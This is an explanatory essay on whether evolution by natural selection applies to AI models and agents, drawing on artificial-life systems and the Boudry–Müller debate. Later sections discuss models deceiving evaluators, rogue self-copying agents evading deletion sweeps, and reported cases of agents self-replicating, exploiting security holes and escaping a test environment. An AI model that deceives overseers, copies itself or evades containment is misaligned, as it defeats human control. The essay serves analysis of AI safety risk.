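# Do artificial life results about selection apply to AI models and agents?

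## Digital organisms, AI populations and what selection requires

Artificial life researchers build and study systems that have some of the properties of living things, mostly in software. One branch of the field works with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, make copying errors, and compete for memory or processor time. Since about 1990, researchers have run populations of these programs for thousands of generations. They have seen the programs become robust to mutation, live off one another as parasites, cheat and cooperate, and have also seen the supply of new adaptations level off.

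Companies and individuals now run many copies of AI models and of the agents they build on them, and these copies differ. Researchers disagree on whether such systems will evolve by natural selection in any serious sense. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites both sides and notes that the argument has mostly stayed abstract. Artificial life experiments are more concrete, but nobody can apply their results to AI populations without knowing what selection requires.

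### Three conditions

The usual starting point is the biologist Richard Lewontin's review *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in reproduction). As long as all three hold, the population will change.

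The list is useful outside biology because it requires so little. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so either genes or culture would do, provided that parents and offspring correlate. The individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides sooner will still make up a growing share of the population. The individuals don't have to be cells, either. Lewontin cites experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in a test tube, with occasional mistakes. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows the copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Strictly speaking, the RNA did not copy itself, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it, and most AI models also depend on something else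 to copy them.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argued that Lewontin's requirement that fitness itself be heritable was too strong. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height never again affects reproduction. A heritable trait that affects reproduction is therefore enough. Parents and offspring also need only resemble each other more closely than individuals picked at random from different generations.

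Godfrey-Smith remarks in passing that variation does not have to be random. Darwinian evolution can work on changes already biased towards what is useful, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. He also remarks that biology has no theoretical need for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection, so a population with a breeder or designer can still meet the three conditions. If one type dies off faster than another and nothing reproduces, the mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith largely sides with those who do not count this as evolution by natural selection. The same would apply to a company that only retires its worse models.

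### The conditions at work in one program

A digital organism can meet all three conditions with a few dozen instructions. Some of these form a loop that reads one instruction, writes it into free memory, moves on by one place, and repeats until the end of the list. The program then splits off the copy as a separate program, and the simulated computer starts to execute that one too. Perfect copying would make every program identical, so the experimenter provides variation by making the copying slightly unreliable, which now and then puts a wrong instruction in the copy. Many errors break the loop, and a program with a broken loop leaves no descendants. If an error spares the loop, the loop copies it along with everything else, which provides heredity. The differences in reproduction come from processor time. If two programs get the same number of processor steps, the one that needs fewer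 steps per copy will make more copies.

An example of Godfrey-Smith's shows how strong this effect of speed is. Individuals of type A split in two after one day, and individuals of type B after two days. Everyone leaves exactly two offspring, so a plain count of offspring per individual finds no difference in fitness. The difference appears in the daily growth factor λ, which for each type solves

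1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x)

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A the equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ, which gives λ = 2. For B it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², which gives λ = √2, or about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each type, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days, and A has gone from half the population to 97 per cent of it. A simulated memory fills up and growth stops, but as long as deletion strikes both types alike, the shares keep moving in the same direction. Fitness, the expected number of viable descendants that a variant leaves, therefore means little unless one says over what stretch of time.

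### Tierra and Avida

*Avida*, by Ofria and Wilke, describes an early attempt at such a world, which Steen Rasmussen built in 1990. Its copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction, and the programs soon wrote code into each other until no proper self-replicator survived. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, prevented this by protecting memory in his system Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). An organism in Tierra is a block of instructions in a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. Only that organism can write in its block, but its neighbours can read and execute the code there. Ray wrote the ancestor by hand, using 80 instructions in a language that has 32 different ones. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, allocates a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction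 at a time and divides. This takes 839 steps the first time and 813 after that. A scheduler, the "slicer", gives each organism a short burst of processor time in turn. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts to kill organisms, mostly old ones and ones whose instructions keep failing. Copying flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error.

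Ray set the organisms no task. Ofria and Wilke report that they slowly became shorter, because a shorter program takes less time to copy, and that some became shorter still by using their neighbours' copying code, which made them parasites. Ray could still influence selection by choosing how the length of a burst depended on the length of the program. Equal bursts favour short programs, while bursts proportional to length favour neither short nor long ones.

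In 1992 Chris Adami gave Tierra's organisms extra processor time if they output the right answer to a simple mathematical problem. This worked, but he found the system limiting, and in the summer of 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to write a new one, Avida. Each organism in Avida has its own simulated processor and memory, and in most experiments it can neither read nor run its neighbours' code. Its genome is a list of typically 50 to 1,000 instructions, drawn by default from a set of 26. One of these copies a single instruction, but with a probability that the experimenter chooses, it instead writes a random instruction that the processor can execute. The world has a fixed number of cells with room for one organism each, so a newborn that lands in an occupied cell kills the occupant. An organism's processor time is proportional to a number called merit, which it raises by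 carrying out computations that the experimenter rewards, by default nine logic operations. The reward depends only on the output, and organisms find many different ways to produce it. Ofria and Wilke reported a speed of 20,000 generations a day for a population of 10,000, on what was then a modern desktop computer.

### Language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts these weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Ordinary use does not change the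 weights.

Training usually relies on gradient descent. The training program shows the network a piece of text, measures by an error L how badly it predicted the next token, and calculates for each weight w how L would respond to a small change in it. Then it replaces every weight at once by

w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size, and moves on to more text. Each weight thus takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a model that somebody has already trained, usually with a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which gives most people who want a model of their own a good reason to begin with a copy of someone else's.

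An agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with its instructions, its memory and the code around it. That code gives the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), any notes from earlier sessions, and the task. If the model outputs a command, such as to search the web or run a program, the code executes it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task ends. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently if their instructions, memory or code differ.

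### What people and programs copy

A model's weights are the most obvious candidate for its genome. People constantly copy the files that store them. A company loads the same file onto many machines, and anyone can download weights that a developer has published, which the developer cannot then recall. But the copies are exact. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that reproduced by copying its own weight file would replicate without evolving, because its offspring would not differ. Variation arises when someone fine-tunes a copy, choosing the examples that gradient descent uses to change the weights.

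An experimenter can treat weights the way Avida treats instructions. In *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), simulated creatures with small neural networks for brains gather energy, and a creature with enough of it can reproduce. The simulator copies its weights to a child and adds random perturbations. Ray might have had doubts about this. He distinguished organisms that copy themselves from data structures that a simulator copies, and he argued that selection in the second kind of simulation could never be as creative, because the designer had built in the criteria. In *JaxLife* the simulator does the copying, but nobody ranks the creatures, and survival depends on finding energy. Who does the copying and who sets the criteria are therefore separate questions, and one has to ask both about AI systems.

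Merged models have more than one parent. Someone combines the weights of two or more fine-tuned versions of the same original model, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the versions. A person, or a search program that a person has set up, picks the parents and the proportions. Merging produces a new combination of the parents' differences, much as sexual reproduction does, although those differences came from training.

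System prompts are ordinary text, so copying one takes almost no effort. People usually edit the copies, and increasingly they have a language model do the editing. Pilgrim and colleagues used this kind of copying and editing in a selection experiment. They ran markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. The agents all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite its prompt "with variation" for the replacement. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in one that charged for every token of output. In a neutral control, which copied and rewrote prompts in the same way but removed agents and chose parents at random, accuracy rose from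 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out that rewriting by itself favours more elaborate prompts, so some of the rise to 94 per cent may not be due to selection.

An agent's memories are notes that it writes based on what happened to it and keeps between sessions. The surrounding software loads them into the next session or, if an operator arranges it, into a new agent. Biologists would call this the inheritance of acquired traits.

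Finally, programmers copy agent code from one project to another and change it for their own purposes. Language models now write some of the changes. Hintze points to evolutionary systems in which a language model proposes changes to programs or to the code of agents. The code is what reproduces in these systems, and the model supplies its mutations.

A single agent thus combines parts with separate lines of descent. For example, new weights may run under an old prompt, and one piece of code may serve many models. Lewontin describes a similar conflict between levels in biology, a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones inside the cell, but cells left with only the abnormal kind die. Selection among particles therefore opposes selection among organisms. In principle, a prompt could likewise spread while the agents that carry it do badly. Any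 claim that "AI agents" are under selection has to specify which part people or programs are copying.

### Four differences

AI models are much larger than the digital organisms in Tierra and Avida. Ray's ancestor has 80 instructions, whereas Qwen3-0.6B, which Hintze counts among the smallest pre-trained language models, has about 600 million weights. A digital organism also copies itself whenever it has the processor time, while people still control most copying of AI systems. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls this a "breeder" scenario, as opposed to an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from the environment. An experimenter can hold Avida's rewards constant for a whole run, but the users, tasks, prices and rival models around an AI system keep changing. New variants of digital organisms come from random mutation, while those of AI systems come from training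 and design. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN's account of *Evolvable AI*, these need not wait for a lucky mutation.

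## The argument over whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that the outcome would be bad for people. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) argues in three steps that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, that it may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies that erode human control.

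The claim about AI development is easier to defend. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise it in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising the rest of the argument. There are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. Competition creates selection pressure because companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and hand them more and more decisions. Hendrycks expects those agents to deceive, seek power and have few moral scruples. One careful developer would not change much, because other developers' less altruistic agents would displace its own.

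The argument that selection favors selfishness comes from biology. Animals that protect themselves and gather resources leave more offspring in nearly all circumstances. Altruism evolves under narrower conditions, such as when the help goes to relatives or the recipient can return it. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between humans and AI systems that surpass humans in every kind of thinking.

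A more common argument for the same fear, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running and to gather resources. That argument would apply even to a single AI system that nobody copied, whereas Hendrycks's argument requires a population.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dogs do too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of the difference, and people often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI. Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, sees little theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction strongly affects which traits evolve. They accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions,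 using a broad one that includes breeding to show that AI systems will undergo selection, and then predicting the results of blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it escapes that control. The control can be partial, as most house cats still choose their own mates. By this criterion, commercial AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

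The word "selfish" also has two meanings in this argument. Biologists sometimes call genes selfish as a metaphor for how genes that promote their own copying become more common. A cocker spaniel's genes are selfish in this sense, because people liked floppy ears and bred more spaniels, but that doesn't show that the spaniel is selfish. An AI system would be selfish in roughly the ordinary sense if it understood its own situation and its continued existence was one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers wanted. Selection can make a model common without giving it such a goal.

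Selection can act on something that depends on others to copy it, though some writers go further than Boudry and Friederich and doubt that anything people have to copy can evolve in a way that matters. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes replication without human intervention a precondition for computers to evolve and succeed humans. But parasites evolve even though, as bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs*, they depend on hosts that a different genome built. Spiegelman's RNA also evolved while depending on something else to copy it. Unlike a cell that copies a virus, however, a developer can inspect a model first and refuse to copy it.

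Competition might still force developers to accept models that they would rather refuse. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies and states competed. Airlines publish their safety records to win passengers, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition does not have to erode safety, but the improvements depended on customers, courts and regulators who could recognise a failure. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand deep learning systems much less well than aeroplanes.

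### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions are a yes-or-no test, but populations can meet them to different degrees. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treated these degrees as dimensions of an abstract "Darwinian space", in which each evolving population has a position. Paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one region and marginal cases lie further away. One dimension is the fidelity of copying, which has to be high but not perfect. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, or whether small changes to a variant usually make only small differences to its success. A third is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than on accident. A fourth is reproductive specialisation, such as the division between egg or sperm cells and the rest of an animal's body.

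For AI, Boudry and Friederich also consider how large the changes are and whether inheritance runs only from parents to offspring or sideways between lineages as well. They give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process, by designing the variants or choosing among them.

The four populations in this table differ on most of these dimensions.

| Dimension | Digital organism | Dog breed | Commercial language model | Escaped self-copying agent |
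|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | At a rate the experimenter sets | Very rare, but each litter reshuffles the parents' genes | Practically none in the weight file | Practically none, unless the agent alters its copies |
| Typical change | One random instruction | Small and random | Large and designed | Unknown; random or designed |
| Inheritance | Usually one parent | Two parents | Earlier models, plus ideas and data from rivals | One parent, perhaps with code from elsewhere |
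| Basis of success | Copying speed, and in Avida also rewarded computations | The breeder's taste | Ability and price, but also the developer's reach | Finding computers and avoiding deletion |
| Control of copying | The program itself, in a world that people built | The breeder | The developer, or anyone who holds published weights | The agent itself |

A commercial language model is far from the paradigm on almost every row. The escaped agent is closer in one respect, since no breeder controls its copying. But as the first row shows, escape alone would not start evolution, because the agent would also need some source of heritable variation. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied, and that is enough to keep a species varied. Exact copying, as with Hintze's weight files, rules evolution out, and Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses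 as marginal cases for this reason. If an escaped agent planned the changes to its own copies, Boudry and Friederich would not call the process blind.

A digital organism in Avida does not fit neatly under either domestication or ferality. People decide which computations are rewarded with processor time, but nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. When a model's weights are published, a person may decide to make each copy while nobody sets the selection criteria for the whole population. Boudry and Friederich's criterion works best where the same people set the selection criteria and decide what gets copied.

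### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in their April 2026 *PNAS* article on evolvable AI. Their breeder scenario matches domestication, and their ecosystem scenario matches ferality. They too consider the breeder scenario less dangerous, but they are much less confident that it will last. They expect human control to erode in open environments.

Müller and colleagues use Tierra and Avida as evidence for what happens in an ecosystem. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that after parasites appeared in Tierra, hosts became resistant to them and other programs came to exploit the parasites. Cooperative forms also appeared, and cheats invaded them. In Avida, coevolution between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish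 behaviour is the default wherever multiplication, heredity and variation combine with selection in an ecosystem.

They also conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, since none of these programs was intelligent. They argue that the danger doesn't require a motive either, and give the example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. If they are right, an AI population could do serious harm even if none of its members was selfish in the ordinary sense, so showing that AI systems lack selfish goals would not show that they are safe.

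The digital organisms in Tierra and Avida support the claim that cheating and parasitism can follow if programs copy themselves with errors and compete without a breeder. They cannot show that AI systems will come to meet those conditions, because the designers of Tierra and Avida built them in. Müller and colleagues think AI development is gradually becoming more like an ecosystem, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people choose the coding tests whose scores largely determine which of those agents leave offspring.

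The two sides also draw opposite lessons from sideways inheritance. Boudry and Friederich argue that it tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". Müller and colleagues compare it to bacteria picking up resistance genes from quite different lineages. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they suggest that a language model could likewise predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that does it. Both points can be true. Such a population would be less Darwinian than a population of digital organisms, but it might adapt much faster. How closely a population fits the standard Darwinian model is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is.

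### Open weights and many selectors

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication analogy assumes centralised control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copying and changing them takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They describe this as "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions good at attacks.

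Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, with no central programme. He argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI lineages will converge on one type, such as a selfish and domineering one. If a criminal selects an AI system for attacks, he argues, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, and he compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive.

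He is right that selection by many different people is not blind selection. But his point about diversity applies only to traits on which those people disagree. A hobbyist, a company and a criminal may want different things from a model but all prefer one that is cheap to run and easy to modify. Such traits could spread through every lineage without anyone having chosen that overall result. Whether any dangerous traits are among them depends on what people actually copy, which we can't learn from the dog analogy.

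### Ability, docility and deception

Müller and colleagues see one main flaw in the analogy between farm breeding and AI development: developers select for cognitive ability, which is what allows people to control other species. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of corn, which don't help an animal or plant escape them. Boudry answers that developers have improved chess programs for decades, and that the programs now far outplay any grandmaster but have not become harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance needs either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

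The chess example shows that a system can be very good at one task without any wish to dominate. But Müller and colleagues worry about the means of escaping control, which a chess program lacks because it can only choose moves. An agent that can write code and use other computers might cause trouble just by pursuing an assigned task too zealously.

Breeders may also fail to notice what they have bred. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", the outward behaviour, and that this limits what they can find out about rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a model fails badly in one run out of 100,000 and its developer tests 10,000 independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

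(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

so the model passes nine times out of ten. With a million runs a day after release, it would then fail about ten times daily. During testing, the developer would usually have no reason to prefer a model without the fault.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging by outward traits carries some risk, but notes that breeders relied on those traits alone for millennia because they knew nothing about genes. That is true, but their results were not always harmless. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

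A model that could deceive its evaluators would make the breeder's work even harder. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI system that understood the selection criteria could hide its motives. But they object that such a system would already be selfish, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, deceptive systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without ever provoking developers to select against them. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

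Müller and colleagues say that language models already show deceptive competence. Boudry attributes this to training on human writing, which leads a model to continue a story about a rogue AI in the expected way. He argues that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, while a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories respond with retraining and select against it in later releases. Laboratories can only respond to deception they detect. If their response affects which models they keep, a model that deceives them successfully avoids the penalty, and its propagation does depend on whether it deceives them.

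Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of the deception is secondary. Whether it comes from evolution or training, it could give an AI system leverage over people, which the system might use to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. This account places evolution after deception, so it avoids Boudry and Friederich's circularity objection but no longer supports the claim that natural selection made the system deceptive.

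### Containment and computer viruses

Both sides accept that feral AI systems, once they existed, would be hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues compare containment to antibiotics. If a measure misses some of its targets, the survivors produce the next generation, and any heritable trait that helped them escape becomes more common.

Suppose that defenders sweep a network at regular intervals and delete 95 per cent of the copies of a rogue agent, and that each surviving copy becomes ten before the next sweep. Each round then multiplies the population by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A variant that evades deletion half the time grows by a factor of 0.5 × 10 = 5 per round. If there are a million ordinary copies and one evasive copy at the start, there will be, on average, 15,625 of each after six rounds. The total will have fallen by almost 97 per cent, but it will rise in every later round.

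Without the evasive variant, twenty rounds of the same sweeps would reduce a million copies to about one. Müller and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that control will select for circumvention unless it is "100% efficient". Imperfect control can succeed if it removes copies faster than they multiply and no evasive variant appears before they are all deleted. Its success depends as much on how often copies change in heritable ways as on how many escape deletion.

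Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably go feral, by accident or through malice, but he expects a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe. As a precedent, he cites computer viruses and worms, which have been in the wild since the 1980s. Some alter their own code, yet defenders have kept up. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that docile AI systems could help hunt the feral ones.

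Boudry and Friederich had classed most computer viruses as marginal cases because their copies do not vary, so the precedent mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers. It is weaker evidence about malware that evolves by itself. Boudry also names humans as an exception to his rule about parasites and predators, because they drove several large animal species to extinction. He does not expect feral AI to repeat this, because it would have to compete with domesticated AI.

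One of his readers noted in his favour that feral dogs, which descend from animals that people bred, still behave more like dogs than like wolves. An escaped agent would likewise start with whatever traits its developers had trained into it. Selection could remove the traits that slowed its copying, but only if variants without them arose, and that might take a long time.

### How close the danger is

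Boudry summarized his case in a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), in which he called his opponents' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July, citing one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models copied themselves by exploiting security holes. They acknowledge that neither is a result of evolution, but argue that the ability to self-copy allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Their argument is reasonable with respect to copying, but the table's first row still applies, and they cite no case of self-copying agents whose descendants inherited changes.

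A reader commenting on Boudry's next essay cited a more recent case in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The reader thought the distinction between domesticated and feral no longer held in this case. The agents had certainly escaped control of their actions. To evolve, they would also have had to leave varied descendants, and the comment gives no evidence that they did.

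Part of the remaining dispute is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for the opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. They cannot resolve this disagreement with evolutionary theory. In practice, they are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want stricter measures, and HUN-REN reports that they recommend "absolute and complete" centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

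After three years of argument, the participants largely agree on what would make an AI population dangerous: copying that people do not control, changes that copies inherit, and an environment in which harmful variants spread. Analogies with dogs, bacteria or Tierra helped to identify these conditions, but cannot show whether a given population of AI systems meets them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check each system directly. They would look for five properties:

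- the ability to replicate or start new instances without human help
- prompts, memories, code or other parts that persist from one version to the next
- ways for these parts to change, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- pressures that favour some versions, including benchmarks, user engagement and evasion of control
- access to browsers, cloud computers or other parts of the outside world

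Rana and Singh also want developers to record the descent of prompts, memories and merged models. These records would let people count how many copies each variant leaves, which can't be worked out from the five properties alone. A system could have all five properties and still hardly evolve if the differences between its versions had little effect on how often they were copied.

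## How far artificial life results depend on the design of the experiment

Müller and colleagues treat Tierra and Avida as evidence about AI, but people designed those systems, from the instructions to the rewards. Neural networks have no instruction set, so a result that appears with only one instruction set is a poor guide to them. Results that hold across platforms deserve more weight.

### Rewards for simpler functions

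Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how selection can build a function that needs many instructions to work together. Their hardest function, EQU, takes two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is "nand", which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program has to execute nand at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest program the researchers wrote for EQU had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

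Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but computed nothing. An organism that computed a rewarded function multiplied its processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations that the function requires. Computing one of the simplest functions therefore doubled an organism's processor time, and computing EQU multiplied it by 32. Because the factors multiply, an organism that computed all nine functions got 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processor time as an equally long one that computed none.

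When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did. The populations rewarded only for EQU kept smaller genomes, reproduced faster, and tried more genotypes (21.5 million on average, against 12.2 million), so a lack of attempts cannot explain the difference. In another 360 populations, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these populations (34 per cent), and at least once under every combination, so its evolution depended on rewards for simpler functions but not on the reward for any particular one.

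In one population, the researchers traced the whole line of descent. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. It depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. EQU depended on that harmful mutation, because it disappeared when the researchers reversed the mutation in the organism that had EQU.

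Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good answer to their question of whether selection can build complex features out of simple ones, but it leaves open how often an environment that nobody designed for the purpose will reward the right intermediate steps. For AI systems, too, before expecting selection to produce an agent that is very good at avoiding deletion, for example, one has to ask whether being slightly good at it already leads to more copies.

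### Changing the processor

In *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, Bryson and Ofria (2013) kept Avida's basic design and changed the simulated processor. They tested 25 versions of the processor in seven environments, with 200 populations for each combination. The environments rewarded organisms for computing logic functions, producing particular numbers, generating the Fibonacci sequence, sorting ten numbers, or following a marked path.

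Most of the changes had no systematic effect, but two helped in most environments. One let an instruction specify each input and its output separately, which raised the median score on a set of 77 logic functions from 18 to 51 per cent of the maximum. The other replaced Avida's combined input-and-output instruction with two separate ones, which raised that score from 56 to 68 per cent.

The same split reduced the median sorting score to zero. Bryson and Ofria think this was probably because of the scoring. The combined instruction outputs one number and reads the next in a single step, so one mutation can place it in the copying loop, where it outputs the inputs in the order they arrive. Sometimes the inputs are already partly in order, and the organism is rewarded without sorting anything. With separate instructions, echoing the inputs this way takes two mutations and twice the processor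 time. Scores were below 1 per cent of the maximum even before the split, so the populations probably lost these accidental rewards rather than an ability to sort.

This is good evidence that adaptation in Avida does not depend on the details of its language, but it covers a narrow range of platforms. All 25 processors were variations on one design, every population started from a hand-written ancestor, and Bryson and Ofria picked changes that they expected to help. At least one Avida result has prompted tests on a very different platform. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that researchers used viruses that infect bacteria to follow up "survival of the flattest", in which slower but more robust replicators win at high mutation rates.

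### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with an ancestor that can already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, written in BFF, a tiny language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. There are no tasks or rewards. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program, cuts it in half and puts both halves back. Some of the instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so one program can overwrite the other.

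In 40 per cent of the runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. With a version of the language Forth, they took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds, partly because a single byte of this Forth can copy itself. With SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, replicators never appeared, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that this is too long to arise by chance. Yet when they planted one hand-written replicator in a SUBLEQ soup, its copies often took over quickly. The choice of language therefore strongly affected whether replication began, but had much less effect on whether it spread afterwards.

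Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify one another, since the takeovers also happened with random mutation switched off. But they had no reliable way to detect a replicator before it took over. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, presents a detector. It runs a suspected replicator next to random noise, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and after five such rounds checks how many bytes have survived.

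With the detector, the researchers could count how many programs each method had to test, on average, before it found a first replicator:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Letting BFF programs interact | 5 million |
| Drawing every byte at random | 29 million |
| Drawing instructions half of the time | 450,000 |
| The same, but also favouring the byte value 64 | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier to line up the places a program reads from and writes to. Interaction therefore worked better than blind sampling but worse than sampling that used some knowledge of the language. Random search had also produced self-replicating Lisp programs for Koza, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). Knierim and colleagues still found that a replicator needs interaction to spread, so their correction concerns only how the first one appears.

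### Replicators that also solve problems

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to such a soup. They divided 524,288 random programs among 32 grids, or niches. Each program was 32 bytes long and written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each niche had its own polynomial to compute, such as n² + n. Before an interaction, the system tested a program on three inputs. A correct program interacted with a probability of 1, minus a deduction for the number of steps it used, while a program that failed interacted with a probability of 0.3. Passing the test gave a program more chances to overwrite a neighbour with a copy of itself, but its own instructions had to do the copying.

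Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and compute polynomials. The tasks also changed how the programs copied themselves. The early replicators needed all 32 bytes for a long chain of load and push instructions, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for arithmetic. These later replicators also survived mutations better, and they took over even without the tasks, but more slowly.

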